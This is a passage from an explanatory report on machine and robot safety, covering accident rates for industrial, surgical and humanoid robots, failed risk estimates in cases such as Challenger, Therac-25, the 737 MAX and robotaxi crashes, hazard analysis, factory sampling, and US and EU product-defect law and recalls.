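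American workplaces had roughly 300,000 industrial robots on average in those years, or about 2.4 million robot-years. That gives about 2 severe accidents with stationary robots per 100,000 robot-years. The true rate is higher, perhaps twice as high or more, because over 20 states run their own safety programs and most of their reports do not reach the federal database. Those states include Michigan, Indiana, Kentucky and Tennessee, which have many car factories and therefore many robots.

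If each robot runs for 4,000 hours a year, the reported rate is about six severe accidents per billion hours. Accidents and failed stops are different events, so this rate does not show that protective stops fail far less often than PL d allows, which is 10^-6 dangerous failures per hour. Fences keep people away from most robots, so a stop can fail without injuring anyone. A technician repairing a robot may have to work inside the fence with some of the protection switched off, and can then be injured even though no safety function has failed. To measure how often the stops fail, factories would have to record every failed stop, including those that hurt no one.

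The hours people spend near a robot would be a better measure of exposure than the hours the robot runs. Suppose that technicians spend 1% of a robot's running time inside its fence and suffer half of the injuries. Their risk per hour inside the fence is then 50 times the average over all running hours, and a factory that looked only at the average could conclude that its robots were very safe.

### Surgical robots

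Surgeons control most surgical robots continuously from a console, so injury rates for these machines, like those for supervised cars, reflect the person and the machine together. The best-known study, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016), analyzed 10,624 events reported to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. Burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient in nearly 15% of the reports, and an instrument moved or operated when it should not have in 8.6%.

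From 2007 on, reports of injury or death stayed roughly level at 83 per 100,000 robotic procedures, or about 1 in 1,200. The rate of injuries, deaths and switches to ordinary surgery was more than twice as high in more complex operations, such as heart surgery and head and neck surgery, as in gynecology and urology. Some of that difference presumably comes from the patients and the operations, since heart surgery is dangerous with or without a robot. To isolate the robot's effect, researchers would need to compare similar patients who had the same operation with and without one.

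The FDA warns against calculating rates from these reports alone. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events, but doctors and patients report voluntarily, and many reports contain too little detail to establish a cause. A patient may die after robotic surgery from a disease, a surgeon's mistake or a broken instrument. The database includes deaths that the robot did not cause and misses some malfunctions, so a count of its reports can overstate or understate the harm from malfunctions.

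Robotic surgery has since become much more common. Surgeons performed about 2.7 million procedures with da Vinci robots, the most widely used type, in 2024. At the old rate, that many procedures would lead to about 2,200 reports of injury or death a year, more than the 1,535 in the whole 14-year study. The number of reports could therefore rise even if the robots had not become more dangerous. Even a stable rate would not rule out an increase in danger, because the instruments, the operations and reporting habits have all changed since 2013.

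### Humanoids

The public record on humanoids consists of individual incidents. A Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid about 1.3 meters tall, injured a man while trying to get up. In June 2026, another G1 kicked a child. These incidents show that a fairly small humanoid can hurt people standing close to it, but they don't give a rate. Filmed incidents are also more likely to be reported, so a shop-floor injury that nobody films may never become public.

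In a 2025 lawsuit, a former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI alleged that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning one had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. If the refrigerator account is accurate, it shows how much force a malfunction can produce. Estimating how often such malfunctions happen would require the company's test logs, including the hours in which nothing went wrong.

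No American rule for humanoids is equivalent to NHTSA's crash reporting order. Employers must report workplace amputations to OSHA, and manufacturers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about consumer products that could create a substantial hazard. Neither rule produces a public count of humanoid malfunctions or requires companies to publish operating hours.

Without those hours, even a complete list of injuries would leave the rate very uncertain. Suppose that 10,000 humanoids are publicly known to have injured two people in a year. If each robot walks for 50 hours a year, mostly in demonstrations, the rate is 4 × 10^-6 injuries per hour. If each works for 2,000 hours, it is 10^-7, or forty times lower. If only one injury in ten becomes public, both rates should be ten times higher. The type of use also matters, because hours spent repeating a rehearsed dance behind a rope,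 with an operator holding the remote control, are little help in predicting how a robot would behave alone in a kitchen with a child.

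## Why have confident estimates of rare disasters been wrong?

Some machines, such as humanoid robots, have not been in use long enough for engineers to measure how often they fail, so engineers have to calculate it. Some calculated probabilities of disaster have been a thousand or more times too low, usually because engineers made a false assumption, such as that the software contained no mistakes or that a pilot would react within seconds. Their calculations did not include the chance that the assumption was wrong.

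### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this problem into a formula. If X is the disaster and A means that the analysis is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

A safety analysis supplies only P(X given A), the probability of disaster if its own argument is correct.

Suppose that the maker of a household robot calculates a rate of 10^-9 dangerous failures per hour. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, in which case the rate is 10^-5. The expected rate is then

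0.999 × 10^-9 + 0.001 × 10^-5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-8,

which is eleven times the claim. Over 90% of it comes from the possible mistake. Better parts that cut the calculated rate to 10^-12 would lower the total only to 1.0 × 10^-8, whereas checks that cut the chance of a mistake to 1 in 10,000 would lower it to 2 × 10^-9. Modest claims are much less sensitive. If the maker claimed 10^-5 and the rate would be 10^-4 in case of a mistake, the total would rise by only about 1%.

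The rate of 1.1 × 10^-8 is an average over two very different possibilities, so nobody would ever observe it. A fleet of 100,000 robots that runs for 100 million hours a year would have one dangerous failure every ten years if the claimed rate is correct, or 1,000 a year if it is mistaken. The manufacturer would soon know which was true, because a mistaken claim would mean about 19 failures in the first week. Early experience would not reveal the mistake if it concerned a single event that affects the whole fleet, such as a bad update.

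To judge how likely mistakes are, Ord and colleagues looked at error rates in other careful work. By one statistical estimate, journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1–2% of the time. Longer arguments also have more steps that could be wrong. A 1999 analysis used about 30 steps to estimate that the chance of a particle collider creating a form of matter able to destroy the Earth was less than 2 × 10^-9 per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

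The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The argument treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to observe it. After correcting for this, the researchers still put the risk below 10^-12 per year, so a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula gives reason for concern only when a disaster has a plausible mechanism. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world in some way that nobody has thought of, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. A robot that can fall on a child does have a plausible mechanism for harm. If an estimate of one in a billion is mistaken, it is probably too low, because almost any other figure would be higher. For moderate probabilities,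 critics can fairly object that a mistake might have made the estimate too high instead.

In the paper's example, the formula raises a claimed probability of 10^-9 to about 10^-6. The formula also applies to doubts about this correction, so someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the correction is misguided should still estimate about 10^-7.

A harder problem is choosing a value for P(X given not A). Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what it should be for a collider. A critic of the household robot could choose 10^-2 per hour instead of 10^-5, which would raise the expected rate to 10^-5 per hour, and the formula cannot settle the disagreement. The formula does show that extremely small estimates mean little by themselves. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies the argument to court cases, mentions a physicist who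 spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. An arithmetic mistake is vastly more likely than that. For machines, there is at least some evidence of how wrong an analysis can be, because engineers have made confident predictions before.

### Predictions and outcomes

In January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official investigation, that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers at NASA, the US space agency, gave the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

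NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions before retiring the Shuttle in 2011, and lost two, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the chance of losing a Shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, as engineers had estimated, the chance of losing two or more was 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as managers had estimated, the chance of losing two or more was about 1 in a million.

The managers had better evidence available. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought special care might reduce the failure rate below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". The main engines had had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, equivalent to 500 flights of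 one engine. Feynman guessed that at least one more surprise would occur in the next 250,000 seconds, a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per flight, while managers again estimated 1 in 100,000.

NASA also took warning signs as evidence of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, in one case to a depth of one third of the ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so NASA could not rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

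Predictions for nuclear reactors did better. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the probability of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have since brought their total to roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so that figure implies about one melted core. The three best-known accidents melted five: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. (Several early reactors, most of them small, also suffered partial melting.)

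A single tsunami led to all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so the five meltdowns came from three separate accidents. If one accident was expected, as the study implied, three or more would happen by chance about 8% of the time. Five or more independent meltdowns would have a probability of only about 1 in 270. The study also analyzed American plants, whose designs were very different from Chernobyl's. Its estimate was probably too low for the world as a whole, perhaps by a factor of three to five, but that error is much smaller than the one NASA's managers made.

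An estimate can be wrong because the analysis leaves out software mistakes, as happened with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to at least six patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes the fault tree that its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had drawn up in 1983. AECL gave a probability of 10^-11 that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10^-9 that it would select the wrong mode, and justified neither number. It apparently considered only hardware faults in the computer, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced programming errors.

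Hospitals had only 11 of these machines. Even if all of them had run day and night for four years, they would have accumulated fewer than 400,000 hours, so six overdoses imply a rate of at least 1.5 per 100,000 hours.

AECL had some reason to trust the Therac-25's software. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, much of the code came from two earlier models, which had run for years without detectable errors. But one of those models, the Therac-20, also had hardware interlocks, independent devices that stopped the beam if the machine was set up wrongly. Its software had related faults, but they injured nobody, and AECL recognized them only after the Therac-25 accidents. The good record was therefore a result of the software and interlocks together, and AECL had replaced many of the interlocks with software checks in the Therac-25.

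After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the failure. It modified the switch mechanism and its software, and claimed that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. A few months later, a modified machine in Yakima, Washington, overdosed another patient. By Ord and colleagues' reasoning, AECL could not have justified its claim even if its diagnosis had been likely to be right, because a 10% chance that the switch was not to blame and the repair did nothing would have limited the expected improvement to tenfold.

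### Four investigations

Accident investigators can often identify the assumption that failed. In the cases below, the machine's software largely did what its designers had specified.

| Accident | Assumption that failed | Did a component fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | Pilots will quickly recognize and counter an unwanted nose-down command | Yes, a sensor gave false readings on both flights |
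| Uber test car, 2018 | Pedestrians cross at crosswalks, and the safety driver watches the road | No |
| Cruise robotaxi, 2023 | After a collision, the car can safely pull over | No, but the car's map contained an error |
| Patriot battery and British Tornado, 2003 | An object that flies like a missile and does not identify itself is a missile | Yes, the aircraft's identification equipment |

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. In both, a software function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had rated unwanted MCAS commands as "major" instead of "catastrophic", so the Federal Aviation Administration's limit on how often they could occur was one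 in 100,000 flight hours, not one in a billion.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumption, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would notice the unwanted movement and correct it immediately. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the airplane's stabilizer directly, without simulating the false sensor reading that might cause the movement. On the real flights, the same false reading also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the control column, so the crews had to work out which problem to deal with first.

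On the flight before the first crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same airplane, switched off the automatic trim and landed safely. Crews could therefore recover from the fault, as Boeing assumed, but they had to do so almost every time. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and is allowed to cause a catastrophe only once in a billion hours, crews must recover from it in 9,999 cases out of 10,000.

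In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance, and the driving system reported no sensor failure. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 110 meters away. Under Uber's braking limits, it could have stopped in about 40 meters.

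The software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different moments. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement and predicted that she would stay still or continue along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to recognize people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay so that false alarms would not cause violent maneuvers, and relied on the safety driver to handle real emergencies. The driver had been streaming a television show and looked up about a second before the crash.

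These two safeguards were not independent, since a driver is more likely to look away when the car nearly always drives well. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking system. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times.

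On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit and ran over her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. The car's software misread the collision as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped again because it detected a wheel slipping. The software did not recognize that someone was underneath, although a side camera showed her legs throughout.

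The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure. Pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition can be sensible after a side impact, but Koopman argues that a car that has probably just hit a pedestrian and lost track of them should not move again until remote staff approve. A humanoid that lies down whenever it detects a fault would have the same weakness if it could not tell what was on the floor.

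During the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, one of them a British Tornado, killing three aircrew. The UK Ministry of Defence says that the radar display of the battery that hit the Tornado showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the Patriot crew. The aircraft's identification equipment did not respond to the Patriot crew's electronic query, and they fired, as their rules allowed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported a suspected power failure in that equipment, which had seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working.

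In *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US officials attributed the misidentification to the failed equipment. A British ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament, lists that failure as one of several factors, along with the Patriot's wide programmed criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. Those criteria led the Patriot to target an aircraft that was sending no identification signal, though a broken part is easier to name as the cause.

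A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), noted that real missiles were rare in the 2003 Iraq war. The Patriot missile-defense system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, in which most objects that resemble missiles are missiles. But in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. With some 60 batteries deployed, Patriots may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so three million times and misclassified one observation in a million, they would have marked three friendly aircraft as missiles. The crews had learned to trust the software, and the panel recommended giving them more control.

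### Can organizations prevent such accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. A nuclear plant is both, while a university is complex but its problems usually unfold slowly enough for people to correct them. Adding safety devices, such as Uber's one-second delay to protect against false alarms, may not help, because each one creates new interactions.

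Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, answered with examples of organizations that run hazardous systems with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. In these high-reliability organizations, people check each other's work, train constantly and treat small errors as warnings. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can stop operations. NASA, by contrast, largely failed to treat the eroded rings as a warning.

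The two theories are hard to test against each other. Perrow did not specify how often normal accidents should happen, so a decade without one does not refute his theory. The Berkeley researchers chose organizations with good records, and some of these may have been lucky. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the US nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. He found a history of close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better than that record suggested.

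Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment on separately written programs, argues that reliability and safety are different properties, since a part can perform exactly as specified and still do something dangerous. Coding errors contributed to the Therac-25 accidents, but this was unusual. Leveson and Turner write that in most accidents involving computers the requirements were wrong, often because they left out some condition in the surroundings. Leveson's later work therefore treats safety as a problem of control, in which accidents happen when the people, rules and software that control a system fail to keep it within safe limits, whether or not anything breaks.

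### A hazard analysis for a humanoid

Leveson turned this view into a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts begin with the harm they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to it. They then draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to each part of the system, and what information comes back. For each command, they ask how giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or applying it for the wrong length of time could be dangerous. Finally, they look for possible causes of each dangerous case.

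A household humanoid might have a safety computer that can cut power to its motors. The hazard is that the robot falls on someone or keeps pressing against them.

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| The computer does not cut the power | The arm keeps pressing someone against a wall |
| The computer cuts the power when it should not | The robot is in the middle of a step next to a child |
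| The computer cuts the power too early | The robot has not finished crouching |
| The computer cuts the power for too short a time | The arm moves again while the person is still getting free |

The event in the third row might happen because the computer waits for a sensor to report a fully bent knee before it turns off the power. A fully bent knee normally means that the robot is crouching, but on a steep staircase one knee can bend fully while the robot is still upright. If a low battery then triggers a shutdown, the robot falls downstairs. A fault tree made up only of broken parts would not include this accident, because the sensor is accurate and the computer follows its program. The designer could prevent it by also requiring the hips to be close to the floor before the power goes off.

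Analysts can apply the same questions to people and companies. An owner may press the emergency stop at the wrong moment, or a manager may approve an update without knowing that the stair tests failed. STPA still depends on what the analysts think of. If nobody thinks of stairs, the analysis will leave out the fall, just as a simulator would.

### What risk numbers are good for

STPA does not produce probabilities, so a manufacturer that uses it to find a hundred dangerous scenarios still has to decide which to fix first. Numerical analysis can help with that choice even when its estimate of the total failure rate is unreliable. In the fault tree for the factory robot's protective stop, the single contactor had a predicted failure rate of 10^-6 per hour and the scanner 10^-7. If the contactor's true rate were three times lower and the scanner's three times higher, the contactor would still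 fail more often.

The Reactor Safety Study is the classic example. In 1978, a review panel concluded that the study had understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. But the study had found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, the main focus of safety planning. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and coolant leaked out. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling.

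A ranking doesn't help with causes that the analysts left out or dismissed. AECL's figure of 10^-11 made it seem pointless to protect patients against the Therac-25's software. In a new analysis after the accidents, the company gave every software failure the same generic rate of 10^-4 per hour. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* compares this to assuming that every kind of failure in a car is equally likely. But it agrees with AECL that fault trees are useful for showing how failures can combine and which matter most. The new rate was crude but high enough for software to matter in the results. Together with an inspection of the code, the analysis led to ten hardware changes. The most important were interlocks to back up the software, a kind of protection the Therac-20 had always had.

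## How many faulty units are too many?

How many faulty units are too many depends mainly on what a faulty unit can do, whether it gives any warning, and what people lose if the manufacturer recalls every unit. Factories routinely ship batches in which 1% of the units have some flaw, yet Samsung recalled a phone after reports of overheating in about one in 70,000. The hardest cases resemble the household robots with cracked brakes, where nearly every unit is sound, a few could kill someone, and nobody can tell from the outside which ones they are.

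### Sampling in the factory

A factory that cannot test everything it makes can test a sample. In acceptance sampling, an inspector draws n units at random from a batch, tests them, and accepts the batch if no more than c of them are faulty. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the method in the 1920s. The US military used it widely in the Second World War, when it was buying huge amounts of ammunition that a test would use up. If a share p of a large batch is faulty, the chance that the batch passes is

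P(accept) = the sum, for k from 0 to c, of C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n.

Buyers and sellers choose n and c to suit an acceptable quality level, which is roughly the highest average share of faulty units that the buyer will tolerate over a long series of batches. For a level of 1% and batches of 3,201 to 10,000 units, the usual plan in the ISO 2859-1 standard is to test 200 units and accept the batch if at most five are faulty. Under this plan, a batch passes 98% of the time if 1% of its units are faulty, 44% of the time if 3% are, and 6% of the time if 5% are.

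Such a plan works well for scratched casings, because a customer can return the occasional bad one, but it is nearly useless against a lethal fault. If one robot in a batch of 10,000 has a cracked brake, the sample has only a 2% chance of including it, and the batch would pass even then. Inspectors usually set c to zero for dangerous faults, but that doesn't make the sample any more likely to include the bad robot.

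Detecting rare faults takes a large sample. By the rule of three, it takes about 3/p tests without a fault to show with 95% confidence that the fraction of defective units is below p. For one faulty unit in 10,000, that is about 30,000 tests. Slightly fewer are enough when the whole production run is only 100,000 robots. If ten of those have cracked brakes, a random sample of about 26,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the sample misses all ten, they are among the 74,000 untested robots and will go to customers. Showing that the fraction is below one in a million would take 3 million tests, thirty times the size of the run.

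For lethal faults, manufacturers therefore have to inspect every unit or change the design. An X-ray that reveals 90% of cracks would still leave one cracked brake in the fleet on average, and a second X-ray might miss the same hairline crack. Adding a second brake that can hold the arm alone reduces the risk further. If one brake in 10,000 is cracked and the cracks are independent, there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of the 100,000 robots has two cracked brakes. The cracks may not be independent, however, because both brakes could come from the same bad delivery of castings. For some products, such as airbag inflators, which can fire only once, manufacturers can't inspect every unit because the decisive test destroys the product.

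### Defects in American law

In most American states, someone injured because a robot's brake was cracked can claim compensation for a manufacturing defect. The claimant has to show that the robot departed from its intended design, and the manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful or that the fault is rare. If every robot has the same weak brake, the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The number of faulty units matters more before an injury, when a regulator decides whether the manufacturer must warn owners or repair the product.

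The leading decision on that question is *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), which lawyers call "Wheels". It came from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. General Motors (GM) had fitted 810,000 wheels of one type to about 200,000 pickup trucks, and some of them broke. GM's records at first showed 53 failures. The government later collected sworn statements from 160 owners who reported 436 failures. A statistician projected that the government could have documented 1,503, or about one for every 540 wheels, by contacting every owner known to have reported a failure.

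The court held that a vehicle or part has a defect if it is subject to "a significant number of failures in normal operation". It rejected the government's argument that a large number of failures proved a defect whatever their cause, and GM's argument that only failures in trucks kept within its weight limits should count. Normal operation includes carelessness that a manufacturer can foresee, such as moderate overloading, but the court excluded failures from ordinary aging and wear. By this reasoning, the maker of a household robot could hardly excuse the robot's failures around children because the manual tells owners to keep children away.

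"Significant" means more than trivial. The court said that whether failures meet this standard depends on the part's failure rate, the rates of comparable parts, and how important the part is to safe operation. It did not require failures in a substantial percentage of the units made. It also noted that Congress had wanted to balance safety and cost, so manufacturers do not have to build parts that never fail. For a part that should last as long as the truck, the government can rely on the number of failures alone. The manufacturer must then prove that gross, unforeseeable abuse caused them. The court sent the case back for trial on that point because some owners had badly overloaded their trucks. However, a plate on each truck gave a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, which was more than GM's own rating for trucks with these wheels.

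The government can order a warning only if a defect also creates an "unreasonable risk." In 1977, the same court decided two cases in which GM admitted the defect but predicted very little harm. The first concerned the pitman arm, a steering part, in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. According to the trial court (D.D.C. 1974), about 9.3% of these arms had needed replacement, compared with 1.5% to 1.7% in neighboring model years. GM's expert calculated that the roughly 40,000 cars still on the road would together cause about two injuries and had less than a 1% chance of causing a death. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977) nevertheless held that the risk was unreasonable, because a driver whose pitman arm breaks loses control of the car.

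Judge Leventhal, who had written the opinion in Wheels, partly dissented. He thought GM should have a chance to show that the arms broke only when losing the steering was harmless, such as during parking. He also distinguished occasional "lemons", which buyers accept as part of the ordinary risk of driving, from a systematic defect that is common in one class of car. He wrote that eliminating every lemon would make cars prohibitively expensive. On this view, ten robots with unrelated assembly mistakes might be an acceptable result of mass production, while ten with cracks from the same faulty mold would require action.

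The second case involved a plug that could fall out of a carburetor and spill fuel onto the engine. There had been at least 665 fires, but GM predicted at most three more injuries, arguing that most of the plugs that would come loose had already done so. In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), the D.C. Circuit held that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries from such a dangerous part was "unreasonably large". Accepting GM's argument would have rewarded delay. About seven years earlier, the government had decided not to order a warning after GM predicted a steep fall in failures, and the prediction had proved wrong.

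These rulings set a very low threshold, but for a cheap remedy. In the carburetor case, the court stressed that it was only requiring GM to notify owners. (A 1974 law also makes manufacturers pay for repairs, but it took effect too late to apply to these carburetors.) The government also does not always win. In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (D.D.C. 1987), a later case about brakes that could lock the rear wheels, the court confirmed that a non-trivial number of failures shifts the burden of proof to the manufacturer, but GM met that burden.

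The federal vehicle safety agency drew these cases together in guidance that covers self-driving cars (NHTSA, 2016). The agency added the severity of harm to the factors from Wheels, and said that some defects, including those that lead to fires or loss of control, are safety-related however few injuries they are likely to cause. It also quoted Leventhal's remark about systematic defects without mentioning that the remark came from a dissent. NHTSA considers software defective if engineers have identified a fault in it, even if no vehicle has yet failed. Counting faulty units would make little sense in such cases because every copy of the software has the fault, as in Waymo's recall over school buses.

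### Suspect implants in European law

European judges have gone further in one respect, by letting a court treat a device as defective without evidence that that device had a fault. Around 2000, surgeons in Germany implanted the same model of pacemaker in two patients. Five years later, the manufacturer, which Boston Scientific later took over, warned that the batteries could run down early and without notice. Surgeons replaced both pacemakers, and the old ones were gone before anyone could examine them. The patients' insurer sued for the cost of the operations, relying on an expert who put the risk of early failure at 17 to 20 times the normal level.

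Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, a product was defective if it did not provide the safety that a person was entitled to expect. EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH* describes the dispute over whose expectations counted. The manufacturer argued for those of medical specialists, who know that no implant is perfectly safe. Germany's Federal Court of Justice leaned toward those of the patient, who depends on the device and could expect almost no margin of error, but it asked the European Court of Justice to decide.

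In March 2015, the European court ruled that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify any one of them as defective without proof that that unit has the fault. According to Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015), in *Can a normally functioning medical device be a defective product?*, the court relied on the patients' vulnerability and the "abnormal potential for damage". The manufacturer also had to pay for replacement surgery where needed to overcome the defect.

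The European court gave no minimum failure rate. The joined case about defibrillators, implants that correct dangerous heart rhythms with an electric shock, involved four failures in 46,000 devices, or about 1 in 11,500, according to the law firm Noerr's *Federal Court of Justice (also) rules on product liability for medical devices* (2015). That is slightly less than the share of household robots with cracked brakes. Noerr considers it still unclear whether a single failure could make a whole series defective. Bergkamp's *Is There a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test?* (2015) objects that the court avoided the difficult issues and that its test might itself be defective. The lack of a number is a problem for manufacturers because "20 times the normal rate" can describe very different dangers. If 1 pacemaker in 100,000 normally fails early, 20 times that rate is 1 in 5,000, but if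 1 in 1,000 does, it is 1 in 50.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853, applies to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. Its recitals adopt the pacemaker ruling for products such as life-sustaining medical devices when another product from the same series has already proved defective. Each member state must write the directive into its own law, and LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) lists Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania among the early adopters. Countries already differ on details such as compensation for pain and suffering.

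Under the directive, software is a product, including AI systems and cloud programs, and its developer is liable as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. A manufacturer remains responsible for a robot's software after selling it, because the robot stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can send it updates. A product that becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection may also be defective, which could matter for stoppages like the one in Wuhan. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* adds that courts will in some cases be able to presume a defect, or a link between defect and injury, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. That should help people who cannot analyze a neural network themselves.

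### Airbags, telephones and bomblets

The failure rate alone would not predict how companies and governments responded in four well-known cases:

| Product | Units | Known failures or harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takata airbag inflators in the US | About 67 million | At least 28 deaths and 400 injuries | Recall of all 67 million, in stages |
| Guidant Prizm 2 DR defibrillators, by May 2005 | About 26,000 | At least 26 failures, one death | Warning; doctors and patients decided on removal |
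| Samsung Galaxy Note 7, by the first recall | 2.5 million | 35 reports of overheating, no deaths | Exchange, then complete withdrawal |
| US cluster munitions, under a 2008 policy | Up to hundreds of bomblets per weapon | Up to 1% duds allowed | Continued use |

Takata used a propellant, ammonium nitrate, that slowly degraded in heat and humidity. Some inflators then burst in a crash and threw metal fragments at the people in the car. There was one death for every 2.4 million inflators, but most airbags never go off, so the risk should be measured by the probability that an inflator fails when triggered. In tests of inflators from certain Hondas and Acuras of model years 2001 to 2003, up to half ruptured. The fraction of dangerous inflators was also rising as they aged, so the deaths so far understated the danger.

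NHTSA told owners of those Hondas and Acuras to drive only to a dealer for repair. It told most other owners to keep driving with their airbags switched on until parts became available, and gave priority to older cars in hot, humid places. Suppose airbags save a life in one of every 100 crashes in which they inflate. If their inflators kill someone in one of every 1,000 such crashes, the airbags still save ten people for each one killed. But if half of the inflators burst and a tenth of the bursts are fatal, five people are killed for each one saved.

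Samsung faced a much easier choice in September 2016. A phone that catches fire in a pocket or on an airplane gives little warning, and its owner can easily use another phone for a week. The company offered to exchange all 2.5 million phones. But the replacements used another supplier's batteries, and some of those had a different fault. One replacement began smoking aboard an airliner at the gate, and in October Samsung stopped making the phone.

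The limit for cluster munitions was far looser, even though a dud can kill. In 2008, the US Department of Defense decided that after 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that leave no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. At that rate, an M26 rocket, which carries 644 bomblets, would leave about six duds, and a full launcher of 12 rockets would leave about 77. In 2017, the department dropped the deadline and allowed commanders to keep using older types. Failure rates can be far higher in use than in tests. Israel's M85 bomblet, which has a self-destruct mechanism, failed about 1% of the time in trials, but investigators for Norwegian People's Aid estimated that about 10% failed in Lebanon in 2006.

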